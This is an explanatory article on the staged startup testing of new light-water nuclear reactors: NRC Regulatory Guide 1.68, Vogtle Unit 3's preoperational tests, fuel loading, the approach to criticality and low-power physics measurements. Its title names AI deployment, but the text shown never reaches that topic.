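# Startup testing and staged power increases at new nuclear reactors, and their use as a model for AI deployment

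## Why a new reactor is started in steps

The initial test program of a nuclear power plant runs from the end of construction to regular operation at full power. The licensee, the company licensed to build or operate the reactor, carries it out. Its staff first check pumps, valves, power supplies and instruments with no nuclear fuel in the reactor. Then they load the fuel, start the chain reaction at a power too low to warm the water measurably, and raise the power in steps, with tests and a review at each one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States, publishes the standard US description of this work, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), which engineers usually cite as Regulatory Guide 1.68.

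Starting a new reactor in steps makes sense because a reactor can run steadily at almost any power, and because more radioactive material builds up inside it the longer it runs and the higher its power.

### The chain reaction and its controls

A power reactor gets its heat from splitting uranium nuclei. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter nuclei and releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the core or are absorbed by steel and water, while others split more nuclei. Physicists use k for the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the previous generation. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. When k equals 1, the reaction continues at a steady rate, and the reactor is said to be critical.

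A reactor is "critical" when its power is steady, whatever the level. The value of k is 1 in a reactor making a steady ten watts of heat and in one making a steady three billion. Operators can therefore study the chain reaction in a new core at zero-power criticality, where the power is too low to heat the reactor measurably.

Reactivity measures how far a core is from criticality. It is usually defined as ρ = (k − 1)/k, so a core with k = 1.001 has a reactivity of about 0.1 percent. A fresh core has to last a year or more and holds far more fuel than criticality requires, so operators have to absorb the surplus neutrons. They do this with control rods, which absorb neutrons and slide in and out of the core. In a pressurized-water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid under high pressure, operators also dissolve boron, another absorber, in the coolant and dilute it slowly to raise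 reactivity. In a boiling-water reactor, where the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel, they control reactivity with the rods and the rate of water flow.

Operators can control a reactor because a small fraction of its neutrons are released late. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission, and each generation of them lasts far less than a thousandth of a second. In uranium-235, about 0.65 percent appear later, over seconds to a minute or so, as the fission fragments decay. Power rises slowly enough for operators to follow while reactivity stays well below that fraction, but if reactivity exceeds it, power can multiply many times within a second.

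A well-designed core resists a rise in power because hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, and warmer water normally lowers reactivity as well. Designers calculate this effect in advance, but staff can measure only part of it at zero power, because the fuel is then no hotter than the water around it.

If an instrument reading passes a set limit, the protection system automatically shuts the reactor down. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. In a pressurized-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and a trip cuts their current so that the rods fall in within a few seconds. A high-flux trip occurs when the power measured by neutron detectors passes its limit.

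### What stays in the core after shutdown

A trip stops the chain reaction but leaves the fragments of the split nuclei, the fission products, in the fuel. Most of them are radioactive, and they go on giving off heat as they decay. An approximation named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner gives this decay heat as a share of the earlier power:

P(t)/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

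Here P₀ is the steady power before shutdown, T is the time the reactor ran at that power, and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds.

A large reactor might make 3,400 megawatts of heat at full power. By this formula, if it trips after a year at full power, its decay heat is about 37 megawatts after one hour and 16 megawatts after one day. If it trips after a single day at 5 percent power, its decay heat is about 1 megawatt after one hour and 0.15 megawatts after one day. The cooling circuit holds about 200 tonnes of water. If all cooling were lost one day after the trip, the decay heat would warm that water by almost 70 degrees Celsius an hour in the first case and by less than one degree an hour in the second.

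The fission products that matter most to people outside the plant also build up as the reactor runs, but at different rates. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so the amount in the core levels off within weeks and depends on recent power. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and builds up nearly in proportion to the total energy the reactor has produced. After that one day at 5 percent power, the core holds about 0.4 percent of the iodine-131 in a reactor that has run at full power for a long time, and about one seven-thousandth of the caesium-137 that a year at full power would leave. In an accident during the first days, the core would therefore contain much less radioactive material to release and produce much less heat to drive the release.

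The reason the NRC gives in the guide is that staff can more easily correct design or construction faults found during the power increases if the reactor has so far produced little power and few fission products. The agency still wants this phase finished promptly. A licensee that cannot finish it in a reasonable time may have weak operating and maintenance staff, or a basic problem in the design.

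Starting at low power keeps the inventory of fission products small, but it does not prevent a sudden rise in power. If control rods come out too far or too fast, a reactor at 1 percent power can pass 100 percent very quickly. The plant relies on its trips and on limits to rod movement to protect against this, but these are also new equipment. The guide therefore calls for ordering the startup tests so that plant safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

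### What each stage can reveal

The NRC divides the test program into preoperational tests, which take place after construction and before fuel loading, and startup tests, which run from fuel loading up to full power. In the last stage, called power ascension, the licensee raises the reactor from low power to full power in steps and holds it at certain levels, called plateaus, while tests are done.

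| Stage | State of the reactor | What staff can learn here for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Preoperational tests | Construction essentially complete, no fuel in the core | Whether pumps, valves, power supplies, instruments and safety systems work, singly and together |
| Fuel loading | Fuel goes in piece by piece while absorbers keep k well below 1 | Whether detectors respond to real fuel as expected, how water flows through the loaded core, how fast the rods drop into it |
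| First criticality | k reaches 1 with almost no heat | Whether the core becomes critical at the rod position and, where used, the boron concentration that designers predicted |
| Low power | A steady chain reaction at up to about 5 percent of full power | How much reactivity each group of rods controls, how water temperature changes reactivity, whether shielding works against real neutrons |
| Power ascension | Plateaus up to 100 percent | How reactivity changes as the fuel heats up, how power spreads through the core, how the plant behaves under load and when it suddenly loses that load |

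Some of these gaps remain even after a plant passes every preoperational test, because a licensee can check some requirements only after loading fuel. The NRC gives three examples: how the valves on the main steam lines perform at high flow, how the plant responds when the turbine suddenly loses its whole electrical load, and how the fuel and control rods perform.

The guide also covers failures that depend more on how long equipment runs than on the power level. New equipment tends to break early because of manufacturing defects, design errors or careless handling, so the NRC asks that tests last long enough for temperatures and pressures to settle. Past licensees typically scheduled at least nine months for preoperational tests and three months for startup tests, and the agency expects a justification for anything much shorter. It also asks for hold points during power ascension, which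 in pressurized-water reactors come at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power. The licensee may not go past a hold point until named people have reviewed and approved the results so far.

### What Regulatory Guide 1.68 is for

The NRC lists six primary objectives for an initial test program. The tests should give additional assurance that the plant's design is adequate and confirm that the builders constructed and installed the equipment as designed. They should also check the calculations behind the licence, by validating the analytical models as far as practical and verifying that the assumptions used to predict the plant's behaviour in disturbances and accidents were correct or conservative. Finally, the program should let the people who will run the plant get to know it and find out by trial use whether its operating and emergency procedures are adequate.

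The objectives about calculations are important but easy to overlook. Licensees will not break a main coolant pipe at full power as a test, so the case for the plant's safety in a severe accident rests on models. Startup tests let engineers compare the models' predictions with the real plant's behavior in milder events, and any behavior the models did not predict is a finding, even if it is harmless.

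The guide covers only plants cooled by ordinary ("light") water. The NRC published the first edition in November 1973 and revised it in January 1977, August 1978, March 2007 and June 2013, according to its list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. The gap of almost 29 years between the 1978 and 2007 revisions coincides with the long pause in American reactor orders. In its notice announcing Revision 4, the 2013 edition, the NRC said it had added preoperational, low-power and power-ascension tests for new water-cooled plants and addressed design qualification tests, which show that the features of a new design work.

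As law, the guide is weaker than its level of detail suggests. It describes methods that NRC staff consider acceptable for meeting the agency's regulations, and an applicant may propose others with a sufficient justification. The binding rules stand in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and they are short:

- Section 50.34(b)(6)(iii) applies to companies that get a construction permit first and an operating licence later. Their final safety analysis report must include plans for preoperational testing and initial operations.
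- Section 52.79(a)(28) makes the same demand of companies that apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation together. The eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report*, the government's online text of that section, describes the report as an account of the facility, its design bases, the limits on its operation and its safety analysis.
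- Criterion XI of Appendix B to Part 50, the quality assurance rules, requires a test program with written procedures. Those procedures must contain the acceptance limits from the design documents, which is the legal root of the acceptance criterion: the result, fixed in advance, that a test must give to count as passed.

A company must have a test plan and usually follows the guide to write it. The guide's details are binding only if it is part of the plant's licensing basis. Otherwise, NRC staff may not tell the company that departing from it is a violation. The NRC intended Revision 4 for applications then under review and for later ones, and did not intend to impose it on companies that already held licences.

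Applicants must test all equipment important to safety, but to a standard that matches its importance, and the NRC tells them to put more effort into testing the more important equipment.

### The 2023 review and the rule changes of 2025 and 2026

NRC staff reviewed the guide in February 2023 and decided to revise it. They found no fault with its technical content, but guidance on initial tests was scattered over several documents, and the international standards cited in the guide had since changed (the 2013 text relies on a 2003 commissioning guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency). The staff planned to merge two companion guides into it, one on shutting the reactor down from outside the control room and one on compressed-air systems, and to consider test requirements for alternative means of shutdown. They estimated that the work would take a quarter of one employee's year and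 intended to have a draft ready by the end of June 2024. In July 2025 the agency still listed Revision 4 as the newest edition. The section on test programs in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*, which staff use to judge applications, dates from March 2007.

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. By late October 2026 the agency had not finalized any major rule that rewrites the requirement to plan initial tests at water-cooled plants, but a pending proposal would affect part of that requirement's legal basis.

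That proposal is *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July as its most comprehensive update of plant licensing in decades. It would add an Appendix T to Part 50, with streamlined quality assurance criteria that applicants who meet certain conditions could choose in place of Appendix B. Criterion XI would then no longer set the test control rules for those applicants. The proposal would also edit sections 50.34 and 52.79 to match, and it would let applicants depart from the general design criteria, including the requirement for testing in proportion to importance, without seeking an exemption. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) covers 17 main provisions, none of them specifically about initial test programs. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) chose the quality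 assurance criteria as one of five topics to review. Public comment closed on 31 August.

A second package followed in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the package's contents, from earthquake design to control-room staffing, and the list again has no item on initial testing.

Companies can now also apply under Part 53, which the NRC published on 30 March 2026 as an optional licensing framework for reactors of any technology. The eCFR's *Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information* allows an applicant to demonstrate the performance of a safety feature through analysis, test programs, prototype testing, operating experience or a mixture of these. The NRC (2026) proposed separate rules for microreactors on 1 May, with a deadline of 23 November for the final version.

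*Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. The rule amends Parts 50 and 53 so that a company seeking a commercial licence can rely on an earlier authorization of a demonstration reactor by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The NRC describes this as another way to demonstrate a design's safety functions. Evidence from a demonstration reactor helps show whether a design works, but only tests on a later plant can show whether its builders installed the valves and wiring correctly.

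## Tests before fuel is loaded

Southern Nuclear's work on the emergency cooling system at Vogtle Unit 3, a Westinghouse AP1000 pressurized-water reactor in Georgia, shows how a licensee takes equipment from the end of construction to a passed preoperational test. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water, gravity and compressed gas push more water into it from tanks inside the containment, the sealed steel vessel around the reactor. Later, water that has collected at the bottom of the containment flows back to the reactor by gravity through recirculation lines.

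Gravity pushes much less hard than a pump, so a partly blocked pipe could leave the core short of water. Engineers therefore measure the flow resistance of each line, R:

h = R × Q²

Here h is the height of water driving the flow, in feet, and Q is the flow in gallons per minute. A line with a higher R passes less water for the same height.

### From construction to a passed test

The core makeup tanks at Vogtle hold borated water above the reactor. Years before anyone could test them, the plant's licence set limits on R, the resistance to flow between each tank and the reactor vessel. The limits are part of the plant's inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), a list of checks that it must pass before fuel loading. In *Notice of Uncompleted ITAAC 225-days Prior to Initial Fuel Load*, Yox (2017) told the NRC how Southern Nuclear would run the test. Staff would fill each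 tank, open its valves, let it drain into the vessel and calculate R from the fall in water level. The result had to lie between 1.81 and 2.25 × 10⁻⁵. Above that range, water would reach the core too slowly, and below it the tank would empty too soon. Yox also drafted the sentence that would report the results, with "XXX" and "YYY" in place of the numbers.

The flow also depends on the tanks' height. Southern Nuclear's *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.2.03.08c.v.01* (2018) reports a separate check that the bottom of each tank is at least 7.5 feet above the nozzles where the water enters the reactor vessel. For a height of 7.5 feet and the permitted range of R, the formula gives a flow of about 580 to 640 gallons a minute from an almost empty tank if the pressure is equal at both ends.

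Before any such test, construction workers flush the pipes, check the wiring, calibrate the instruments and pressurize the system to look for leaks. They then hand it over to the preoperational test group. The NRC asks for formal controls on this handover, and any unfinished construction work must be too minor to affect the test results. Staff also check whether each valve leaks, opens in time and faces the right way, whether its control-room light shows its true position, and whether each pump turns in the right direction. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* adds prerequisites for emergency cooling tests, including adequate testing of supporting systems, such as the safety batteries, and a supply of sufficiently pure water.

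The test follows a written procedure. In the NRC's outline, the procedure contains the purpose of the test, its prerequisites, special precautions, the starting state of the equipment, the surrounding conditions, the acceptance criteria, the data to record and each step in order, with spaces for signatures. The plant's designers help to set the acceptance criteria, and designated managers approve the procedure. In the last steps, staff have to remove every temporary bypass and return the valves to normal, because a leftover test arrangement could disable the system they have just tested. NRC inspectors get the procedure about 60 days in advance, but their review does not count as approval.

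Southern Nuclear had tested the recirculation lines by May 2020. *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC 2.2.03.08c.i.04* (Yox, 2020) describes the method. Workers filled the large refueling water tank inside the containment as a temporary water supply. They put fixtures in place of the squib valves, which are single-use valves opened by an explosive charge. Then they throttled the flow to imitate the water pressure in a flooded containment, and recorded the flow, the pressure difference and the tank level. Line A had a resistance of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, against a limit of 1.33 × 10⁻⁵. Line B had a resistance of 1.12 × 10⁻⁵, against a limit of 1.21 × 10⁻⁵.

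Both results were about 7 percent below the limit after an adjustment for measurement error. This adjustment can change whether a test passes. If the instruments could be wrong by 3 percent, a reading of 1.30 is below a limit of 1.33, but the true value could be 1.34, so the line should fail.

The test chapter of Westinghouse's document lists tighter limits for these two lines, 1.11 and 1.03 × 10⁻⁵, and both of Vogtle's results exceed them. Yox compares the results only with the limits in the licence, which are the binding ones. Passing a test means the result met the licensed limit. How much safety this provides depends on the analysis behind that limit.

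If a core makeup tank line misses its range, Westinghouse's instructions are to resize the orifice, a narrowing in the pipe that sets the flow, and test the tank again. The NRC likewise requires the licensee to adequately retest any system that is returned to construction workers, repaired or modified during or after preoperational testing. In *Initial Plant Test Program* (1996), a draft of instructions for its reviewers, the NRC also wanted designers to help review such modifications and licensees to approve the results of each test phase before starting the next.

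### Choosing what to test, and how thoroughly

The NRC calls for tests of all equipment and structures that meet at least one of seven criteria:

- They shut down and cool the reactor in normal conditions and keep it safe during a long shutdown.
- They do the same after disturbances and accidents.
- Operators need them to show that the plant is within its safety limits and operating limits.
- They are engineered safety features, which prevent accidents or limit their consequences, or they support such features.
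- The accident analysis in the licence application relies on them.
- They process, store, control or limit the release of radioactive material.
- They must stay structurally intact to avoid damaging safety equipment.

The AP1000's emergency cooling meets several of these criteria. A tank for radioactive waste water may meet only the sixth, but it still needs a test. In plants like the AP1000, which rely on gravity and natural circulation in an accident, the NRC also wants tests of some equipment that is outside the formal safety class but has a large effect on risk.

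The more important a system is to safety, the stricter the rules for testing it. These rules cover the qualifications of the staff, who evaluates and approves the results, and which records the licensee keeps. At an AP1000, for example, NRC inspectors get about 60 days to examine the test procedures for safety systems and their main backups. For less important systems, the licensee only has to provide the procedures before the test.

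The tests of emergency cooling are among the most thorough. They have their own companion guide, the NRC's *Preoperational Testing of Emergency Core Cooling Systems for Pressurized-Water Reactors* (2013), which also describes the AP1000's system. Staff have to show that emergency cooling works in every operating mode and on both normal and emergency power. They also test its support systems with as few working components as the design allows.

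One weakness of grading is that a component rated low may get little testing but still disturb a vital system. The NRC partly addresses this by asking for tests of how systems interact and for simulations of equipment and control failures that could reasonably happen during the plant's life.

### Running equipment until it settles

The NRC calls early breakdowns of new equipment "run-in" failures. A badly aligned motor, for example, may work for half an hour and then seize as its bearings heat up and the gaps between its parts close, so a short test would miss the fault.

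Before fuel is loaded into an AP1000, Westinghouse requires the reactor coolant to circulate at full flow for at least 240 hours, with at least half of that time at 515°F (268°C) or hotter. The coolant pumps turn roughly 1,750 times a minute, so each one completes about 25 million turns in 240 hours. If parts that vibrate with the pumps are prone to fatigue cracks, the cracks have a good chance of developing while the core is still empty. The test is far too short to reveal slow corrosion or wear.

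The NRC's 1996 draft treated the usual nine months of preoperational tests and three months of startup tests as minimums. The 2013 guide is a little more flexible. Vogtle 3 took longer, with almost 15 months between the end of its first large flow tests in spring 2020 and the end of hot functional testing in July 2021.

### Heating the plant without fuel

Those first flow tests, done with the reactor vessel open, showed that water from the safety systems had a clear path to the vessel, as Dalton (2020) reported on 4 May in *Georgia Power Completes Major Systems Testing Milestone*. Tests with the vessel closed were complete by mid-July. Southern Company's *Closed Vessel Testing complete for Vogtle Unit 3* (2020) also lists two completed containment tests, one for strength and one for leakage.

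Cold functional tests came next, mainly to check the reactor coolant system for leaks. In the pressure test that Westinghouse specifies, workers pump the system full of water and raise the pressure in stages. If a weld or pipe wall leaks, they must repair it and repeat the test. Small leaks through valve packing or flanges are acceptable as long as the pump can hold the pressure. This phase ended on 19 October 2020, according to World Nuclear News' *Georgia Power announces two more milestones at Vogtle*. The first fuel reached the site that December, well before anyone could load it.

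In hot functional testing, the licensee brings the plant to its normal operating temperature and pressure without nuclear heat. The reactor coolant pumps warm the water as they circulate it, and electric heaters in the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, supply the rest of the heat. In an AP1000, the pumps add roughly 15 megawatts, less than half a percent of the core's heat at full power.

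Hot functional testing at Vogtle 3 began in April 2021. Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 3 begins Hot Functional Testing* describes a plan to reach operating conditions, then spin the main turbine at normal speed with the plant's own steam, and finish in six to eight weeks. The tests took about three months.

Many faults can appear only when the plant is hot. Pipes grow longer as they heat up, so staff check that the pipes have room to move and do not strike their supports. To measure leakage, operators stop adding and removing coolant and watch the water levels for a set time. They also run the plant with its real operating procedures, so they can find mistakes in the procedures while the core is still empty.

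Westinghouse also planned to test the passive heat exchanger at this stage. It removes decay heat by natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks without a pump. To pass, it had to remove about 52 megawatts, well above the decay heat one hour after a trip from full power, with the coolant leaving the reactor at 520°F. But according to the NRC, a request to amend Vogtle's licence proposed dropping this pre-fuel-loading test and changing the ITAAC item to a test with the pumps running. A test with forced flow shows that the exchanger can transfer heat, but not that water will circulate by itself, as it must if the pumps stop. Westinghouse's plan also includes another natural-circulation test of the exchanger, at low reactor power on the first AP1000.

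The small heat supply also limits what staff can test. The pumps and heaters make enough steam to spin an unloaded turbine but not to generate power at full load, so staff cannot yet test a sudden loss of full load. They can close the main steam isolation valves at normal operating temperature and pressure, but not against the much greater force of full steam flow.

### The finding that allows fuel loading

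The NRC issued Vogtle 3's combined licence years before the plant was complete, so it used inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) to check that the finished plant matched the licence. Each ITAAC item states a design commitment, how it will be verified, and the criterion it must meet. Where an ITAAC test is the same as a preoperational test, the licensee can run it once and record the result under both programs.

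At least 225 days before fuel loading, the licensee sends the NRC a plan for each item that is still open. When it has completed an item, it sends a closure notice explaining why it considers the item complete. The NRC considers test results and inspection findings when it reviews the closure notice, not when it reviews the plan (NRC, 2020). It announces accepted items in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it rejects a notice, it sends the licensee a letter explaining why.

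NRC inspectors examine only a sample of this work, chosen according to risk. One completed NRC *ITAAC Closure Verification Evaluation Form* covers a "non-targeted" item at Vogtle 3, meaning one the NRC had not selected for direct inspection. The reviewer had to answer "No" to any statement on the form that was even partly untrue. This is a strict check of the licensee's closure notice, but the evidence behind such an item also comes mainly from the licensee.

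Inspection still matters because equipment can work normally despite some construction faults. In 2021 the NRC found that Southern Nuclear had not kept safety-related cables far enough from other cables, and had failed to identify and report construction problems with the trays and conduits that carry them. A pump powered by a cable too close to another would start normally in a test, but a later fire or electrical fault in one cable could disable the other.

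Under section 52.103(g) of the NRC's regulations, the licensee may not operate the plant until the Commission has found that the plant meets all the acceptance criteria in the combined licence. Loading fuel counts as the start of operation. Companies that follow the older two-step route need a separate operating licence instead of this finding. The NRC made the finding for Vogtle 3 on 3 August 2022, about a year after hot functional testing ended, and Southern Nuclear began loading fuel that October.

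## Loading fuel, first criticality and tests below 5 percent power

An AP1000 core holds 157 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal tubes filled with uranium pellets. While workers load them, the main danger is that the core accidentally becomes critical with the reactor vessel open and people working above it. No instrument measures k directly, so the crew must infer how close the core is to criticality from the neutrons that reach a few detectors.

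### Loading the core one assembly at a time

The first protection is boron in the water. Under the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, staff sample the water at four depths in the vessel and in each connected system to check that it contains enough boron, evenly mixed. They also isolate every source of boron-free water, because opening one valve by mistake could dilute the coolant.

Fresh uranium gives off too few neutrons for the crew to count, so one of the first eight or so assemblies carries a separate neutron source. From then on, at least two detector channels must each register half a count per second or more from the core. One channel gives an audible signal, so people can notice a change without watching a screen. If loading pauses for eight hours or longer, staff check that the detectors still respond before loading resumes.

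Before each step, the crew has a prediction of how the counts should change, based on calculations or, at later plants, on the records of a similar loading. The crew watches at least one channel while the assembly goes in, takes a count once it is in place, and reviews the result before starting the next step. The NRC also wants a loading order in which each assembly adds less reactivity as the core fills, so that the largest changes come while the core is far from criticality.

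Fuel loading at an AP1000 must stop immediately if a single step unexpectedly doubles the count rate on every responding channel, or raises it fivefold on any one of them. It must also stop if two successive water samples show that boron has fallen by more than 20 parts per million (ppm), and can't resume until someone explains the fall. The looser limit for a single channel makes sense because placing a new assembly next to a detector can be enough to make its count jump. A doubling on every channel is more likely to come from a change in the core as a whole.

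The NRC lists other reasons to stop loading fuel, such as a failed detector, a faulty emergency boron system or a lost voice link between the loading crew and the control room. The written procedure must state what has to happen, or who has to approve, before loading resumes.

Neutron counts do not reliably reveal some loading mistakes. For example, the total count may hardly change if workers swap two assemblies with different amounts of uranium-235. At an AP1000, staff therefore check serial numbers each time an assembly changes hands and track every assembly on a status board. The NRC also asks for a visual check of how each assembly sits and which way it faces, and for independent verification that fuel and control rods are in the right places.

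A senior licensed operator supervises the loading and may have no other duty meanwhile, because a supervisor who also had to run the control room could easily miss a slow rise in the neutron counts. At least two people must be present wherever anyone handles fuel, and crew members on consecutive daily shifts should not normally work more than 12 hours in 24.

In boiling-water reactors, control rods, rather than boron, keep the core subcritical during loading. Staff test each rod as soon as the fuel is in and periodically verify that the partly loaded core is subcritical by a sufficient margin. They normally keep at least three neutron monitors working, compared with two in a pressurized-water reactor.

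### What the neutron counts mean

A core below criticality still multiplies the neutrons from its source. Suppose the source adds S neutrons in every generation. They cause fissions that produce kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after that, and so on. Once the population has settled, the number of neutrons present, N, is

N = S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S / (1 − k)

The sum is finite because k is below 1. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, gives the same result. Engineers call the factor M = 1/(1 − k) the subcritical multiplication. It is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.

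A detector's count rate is roughly proportional to N, so it doubles each time the core covers half the remaining distance to criticality. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993) gives an example in which reactivity rises from −1 percent to −0.5 percent and the count rate rises from 42 to 83 per second. An unexpected doubling during fuel loading is serious because a single assembly may have covered half the remaining distance to criticality.

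M grows without limit as k approaches 1, so a graph of M has no clear endpoint. Operators instead plot 1/M, which falls to zero when the core becomes critical. They rarely know the exact strength of the source, so they divide the first count rate by each later one to get a relative 1/M. This inverse multiplication plot works whether they are adding fuel, withdrawing rods or diluting boron.

As an illustration, take a core in which each ppm of boron lowers k by 0.0001:

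| Boron (ppm) | Count rate (per second) | Relative 1/M | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.950 |
| 1,250 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 1,100 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.990 |

The first 250 ppm of dilution lowers the relative 1/M by 0.5, or 0.002 per ppm. At that rate, it reaches zero at 1,000 ppm. The crew could make this prediction at 1,250 ppm, with half of the dilution still to go. The third point falls on the same line.

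The crew has to wait for the neutron level to settle before each count. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* gives the usual settling time as one or two minutes, and longer close to criticality. A count taken too early is too low, which makes criticality seem further away than it is.

Neutron counts can also show whether a group of fuel assemblies is critical when a calculation is too uncertain to do so. A standard from DOE (1993) describes a test with fuel for BORAX V, an experimental boiling-water reactor in Idaho. Only 16 of the assemblies existed, and the experimenters arranged them in a four-by-four square. A computer model of the square gave k = 1.0032 ± 0.0034, which is slightly above criticality but with a margin of error that extends below it. The real square was slightly below criticality, within that margin, and the inverse count rates showed that 17 assemblies would be critical.

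### When the line bends

The plot is straight only if the count rate is proportional to M and equal steps change k by equal amounts. In a second example from DOE, operators withdraw control rods by 12 inches, two inches at a time, and the count rate rises from 50 to 500 per second. A line through the first two points puts criticality at 22 inches, but the later points put it at about 13. The first inches of withdrawal change k only slightly because the rod tips are at the edge of the core, where there are few neutrons to absorb.

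A badly placed detector can cause a similar error. Suppose the detector in the boron example is so close to the source that 40 neutrons a second reach it directly, whatever the value of k. It registers 50, 60 and 90 counts per second instead of 10, 20 and 50, and the relative 1/M falls only from 1 to 0.83 to 0.56. A line through the last two points reaches zero at 800 ppm, so the crew would expect another 300 ppm of dilution before criticality, when the true figure is 100.

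Loading new fuel right beside a detector causes the opposite error. The detector's count jumps, 1/M drops steeply, and criticality seems closer than it is. This error is safer, but it can stop the work needlessly and lead the crew to distrust the plot.

The geometry changes during loading as fuel fills the space between the source and the detectors. The NRC therefore asks that procedures cover how the source, fuel and detectors are placed, and that staff rescale the counts whenever they move a source or a detector. With several detectors on different sides of the core, a cautious crew can use the earliest prediction of criticality from any of them.

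### The first approach to criticality

Vogtle 3 took about five months to go from the start of fuel loading to a chain reaction, which Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches initial criticality* (2023) announced on 6 March. NucNet's *Unit 3 Achieves First Criticality Marking Key Nuclear Commissioning Milestone* (2023) attributes part of the delay to a pipe in a backup cooling system that vibrated during startup testing.

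Between fuel loading and first criticality, workers close the vessel, and the coolant pumps heat the water to normal operating temperature. Staff cut the power to each control rod's magnets and time its fall, first in cold, still water and later in hot water at full flow. If a rod's time is unusually far from the others, they drop it at least three more times. They also stop the coolant pumps and record how quickly the flow slows, because the analysis of a pump failure assumes that some flow continues while the rods fall.

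At an AP1000, the water must initially contain enough boron to keep the core at least 1 percent below criticality even with every rod withdrawn. Operators withdraw the rods in the same order as in later startups, and only then begin to dilute the boron, so the rods are already above the core and ready to fall. As criticality approaches, operators slow or stop the dilution. The core then becomes critical either as the water finishes mixing or when operators slightly withdraw a few rods they had left partly inserted.

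According to the NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections* (2019), a guide for the agency's inspectors, operators should test the manual shutdown no more than 24 hours before dilution begins. During dilution, they should take a water sample about every 15 minutes and analyze samples at least once an hour.

Before startup, the NRC requires the detectors to register at least half a count per second, with a signal more than twice the noise. At half a count per second, collecting about 100 counts takes 200 seconds, and random variation alone makes that number uncertain by about 10 percent. With a much weaker signal, operators could pass criticality before they noticed a clear rise. Noise hides a rise in the same way that placing a detector too close to the source does. If a channel registers two real counts for each false one, a true doubling raises its reading by only two-thirds, from three to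 five.

The agency also limits how fast power may rise. The reactor period, T, is the time in which power grows by a factor of e, about 2.72:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(t/T)

Operators often express the rate of rise in decades per minute instead, where one decade is a tenfold rise. With a period of T seconds, a tenfold rise takes T × ln 10, or 2.303 × T, seconds, so the rate is 60/(2.303 × T), or 26.06/T, decades per minute. The NRC's limit for the first approach is a period no shorter than about 30 seconds. At that limit, power rises at 26.06/30, or about 0.87, decades per minute and doubles every 21 seconds. The inspectors' manual lists 60 seconds as the typical limit but also lists one decade per minute, a period of 26 seconds, as acceptable.

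A 30-second period requires a reactivity of only about 0.15 percent, far below the delayed neutron fraction of 0.65 percent. Even so, power would grow a millionfold in about seven minutes if nobody acted.

The high-flux trip should stop such a rise if operators fail to. For the first approach to criticality, the NRC wants the trip at its lowest setting, about 5 to 20 percent of full power. During fuel loading in reactors with working control rods, the setting should normally be no higher than 1 percent.

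If power doubles every second and the rods take two seconds to start reducing it after it reaches the trip setting, power quadruples in that time. A trip set at 5 percent therefore allows a peak of 20 percent, and one set at 100 percent allows 400 percent. In a real core, hotter fuel would slow the rise, but at this stage nobody has measured how strongly. Nobody has compared the neutron detectors with the reactor's actual heat output either, so the low setting also provides a margin in case a detector reads too low.

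### Measuring the core at almost no power

The first tests after criticality measure the physics of the core and compare the results with the designers' predictions. They must run at a power too low to warm the fuel, because warming it would change the reactivity and spoil the measurements. Operators at an AP1000 raise the power until they can just detect this effect, then set the upper limit for the tests at 30 percent of the neutron level at which it appeared.

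Staff also check the reactivity computer, which calculates reactivity from the changing detector signal. Operators withdraw the rods slightly, and staff compare the computer's value with one they calculate from the reactor period.

An early test measures the boron concentration at which the core is just critical, to check the designers' calculation of how reactive the whole core is. A large difference from the prediction could mean that the fuel contains the wrong amount of uranium-235 or that the computer model is wrong. The licensee would need to find out which, because the same model is used to predict how the core will behave at higher power.

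The **temperature coefficient** is the change in reactivity per degree of temperature change. Operators warm or cool the coolant while keeping the rods and the boron concentration fixed, then plot reactivity against temperature. The NRC considers at least three points necessary for a good line. The line's slope combines the effects of the water and the fuel, which are at the same temperature. If the slope is −0.009 percent per degree Celsius and designers calculate −0.003 for the fuel, the water's share is −0.006.

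The safety analysis assumes that warmer water will not raise reactivity by more than a set limit. Water expands as it warms and carries some of its dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons, out of the core. If the water contains enough boron, this loss can outweigh the other effects of warming and push the rise in reactivity above the limit. The temperature coefficient, which is the change in reactivity per degree of warming, is then positive, so an accident that heats the coolant also increases the power. The usual remedy is to run with less boron and the rods further in. A coefficient that is too negative is also a problem, because a broken steam pipe cools the water quickly and would then add more reactivity than the analysis allows for.

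**Control rod worth.** A rod's worth is the reactivity it removes when fully inserted. Rods move in groups called banks, so staff insert one bank in steps and record the change on the reactivity computer. They can measure the other banks the same way or by exchanging each one with a bank they have already measured. The individual values and the total must agree with the design within set limits.

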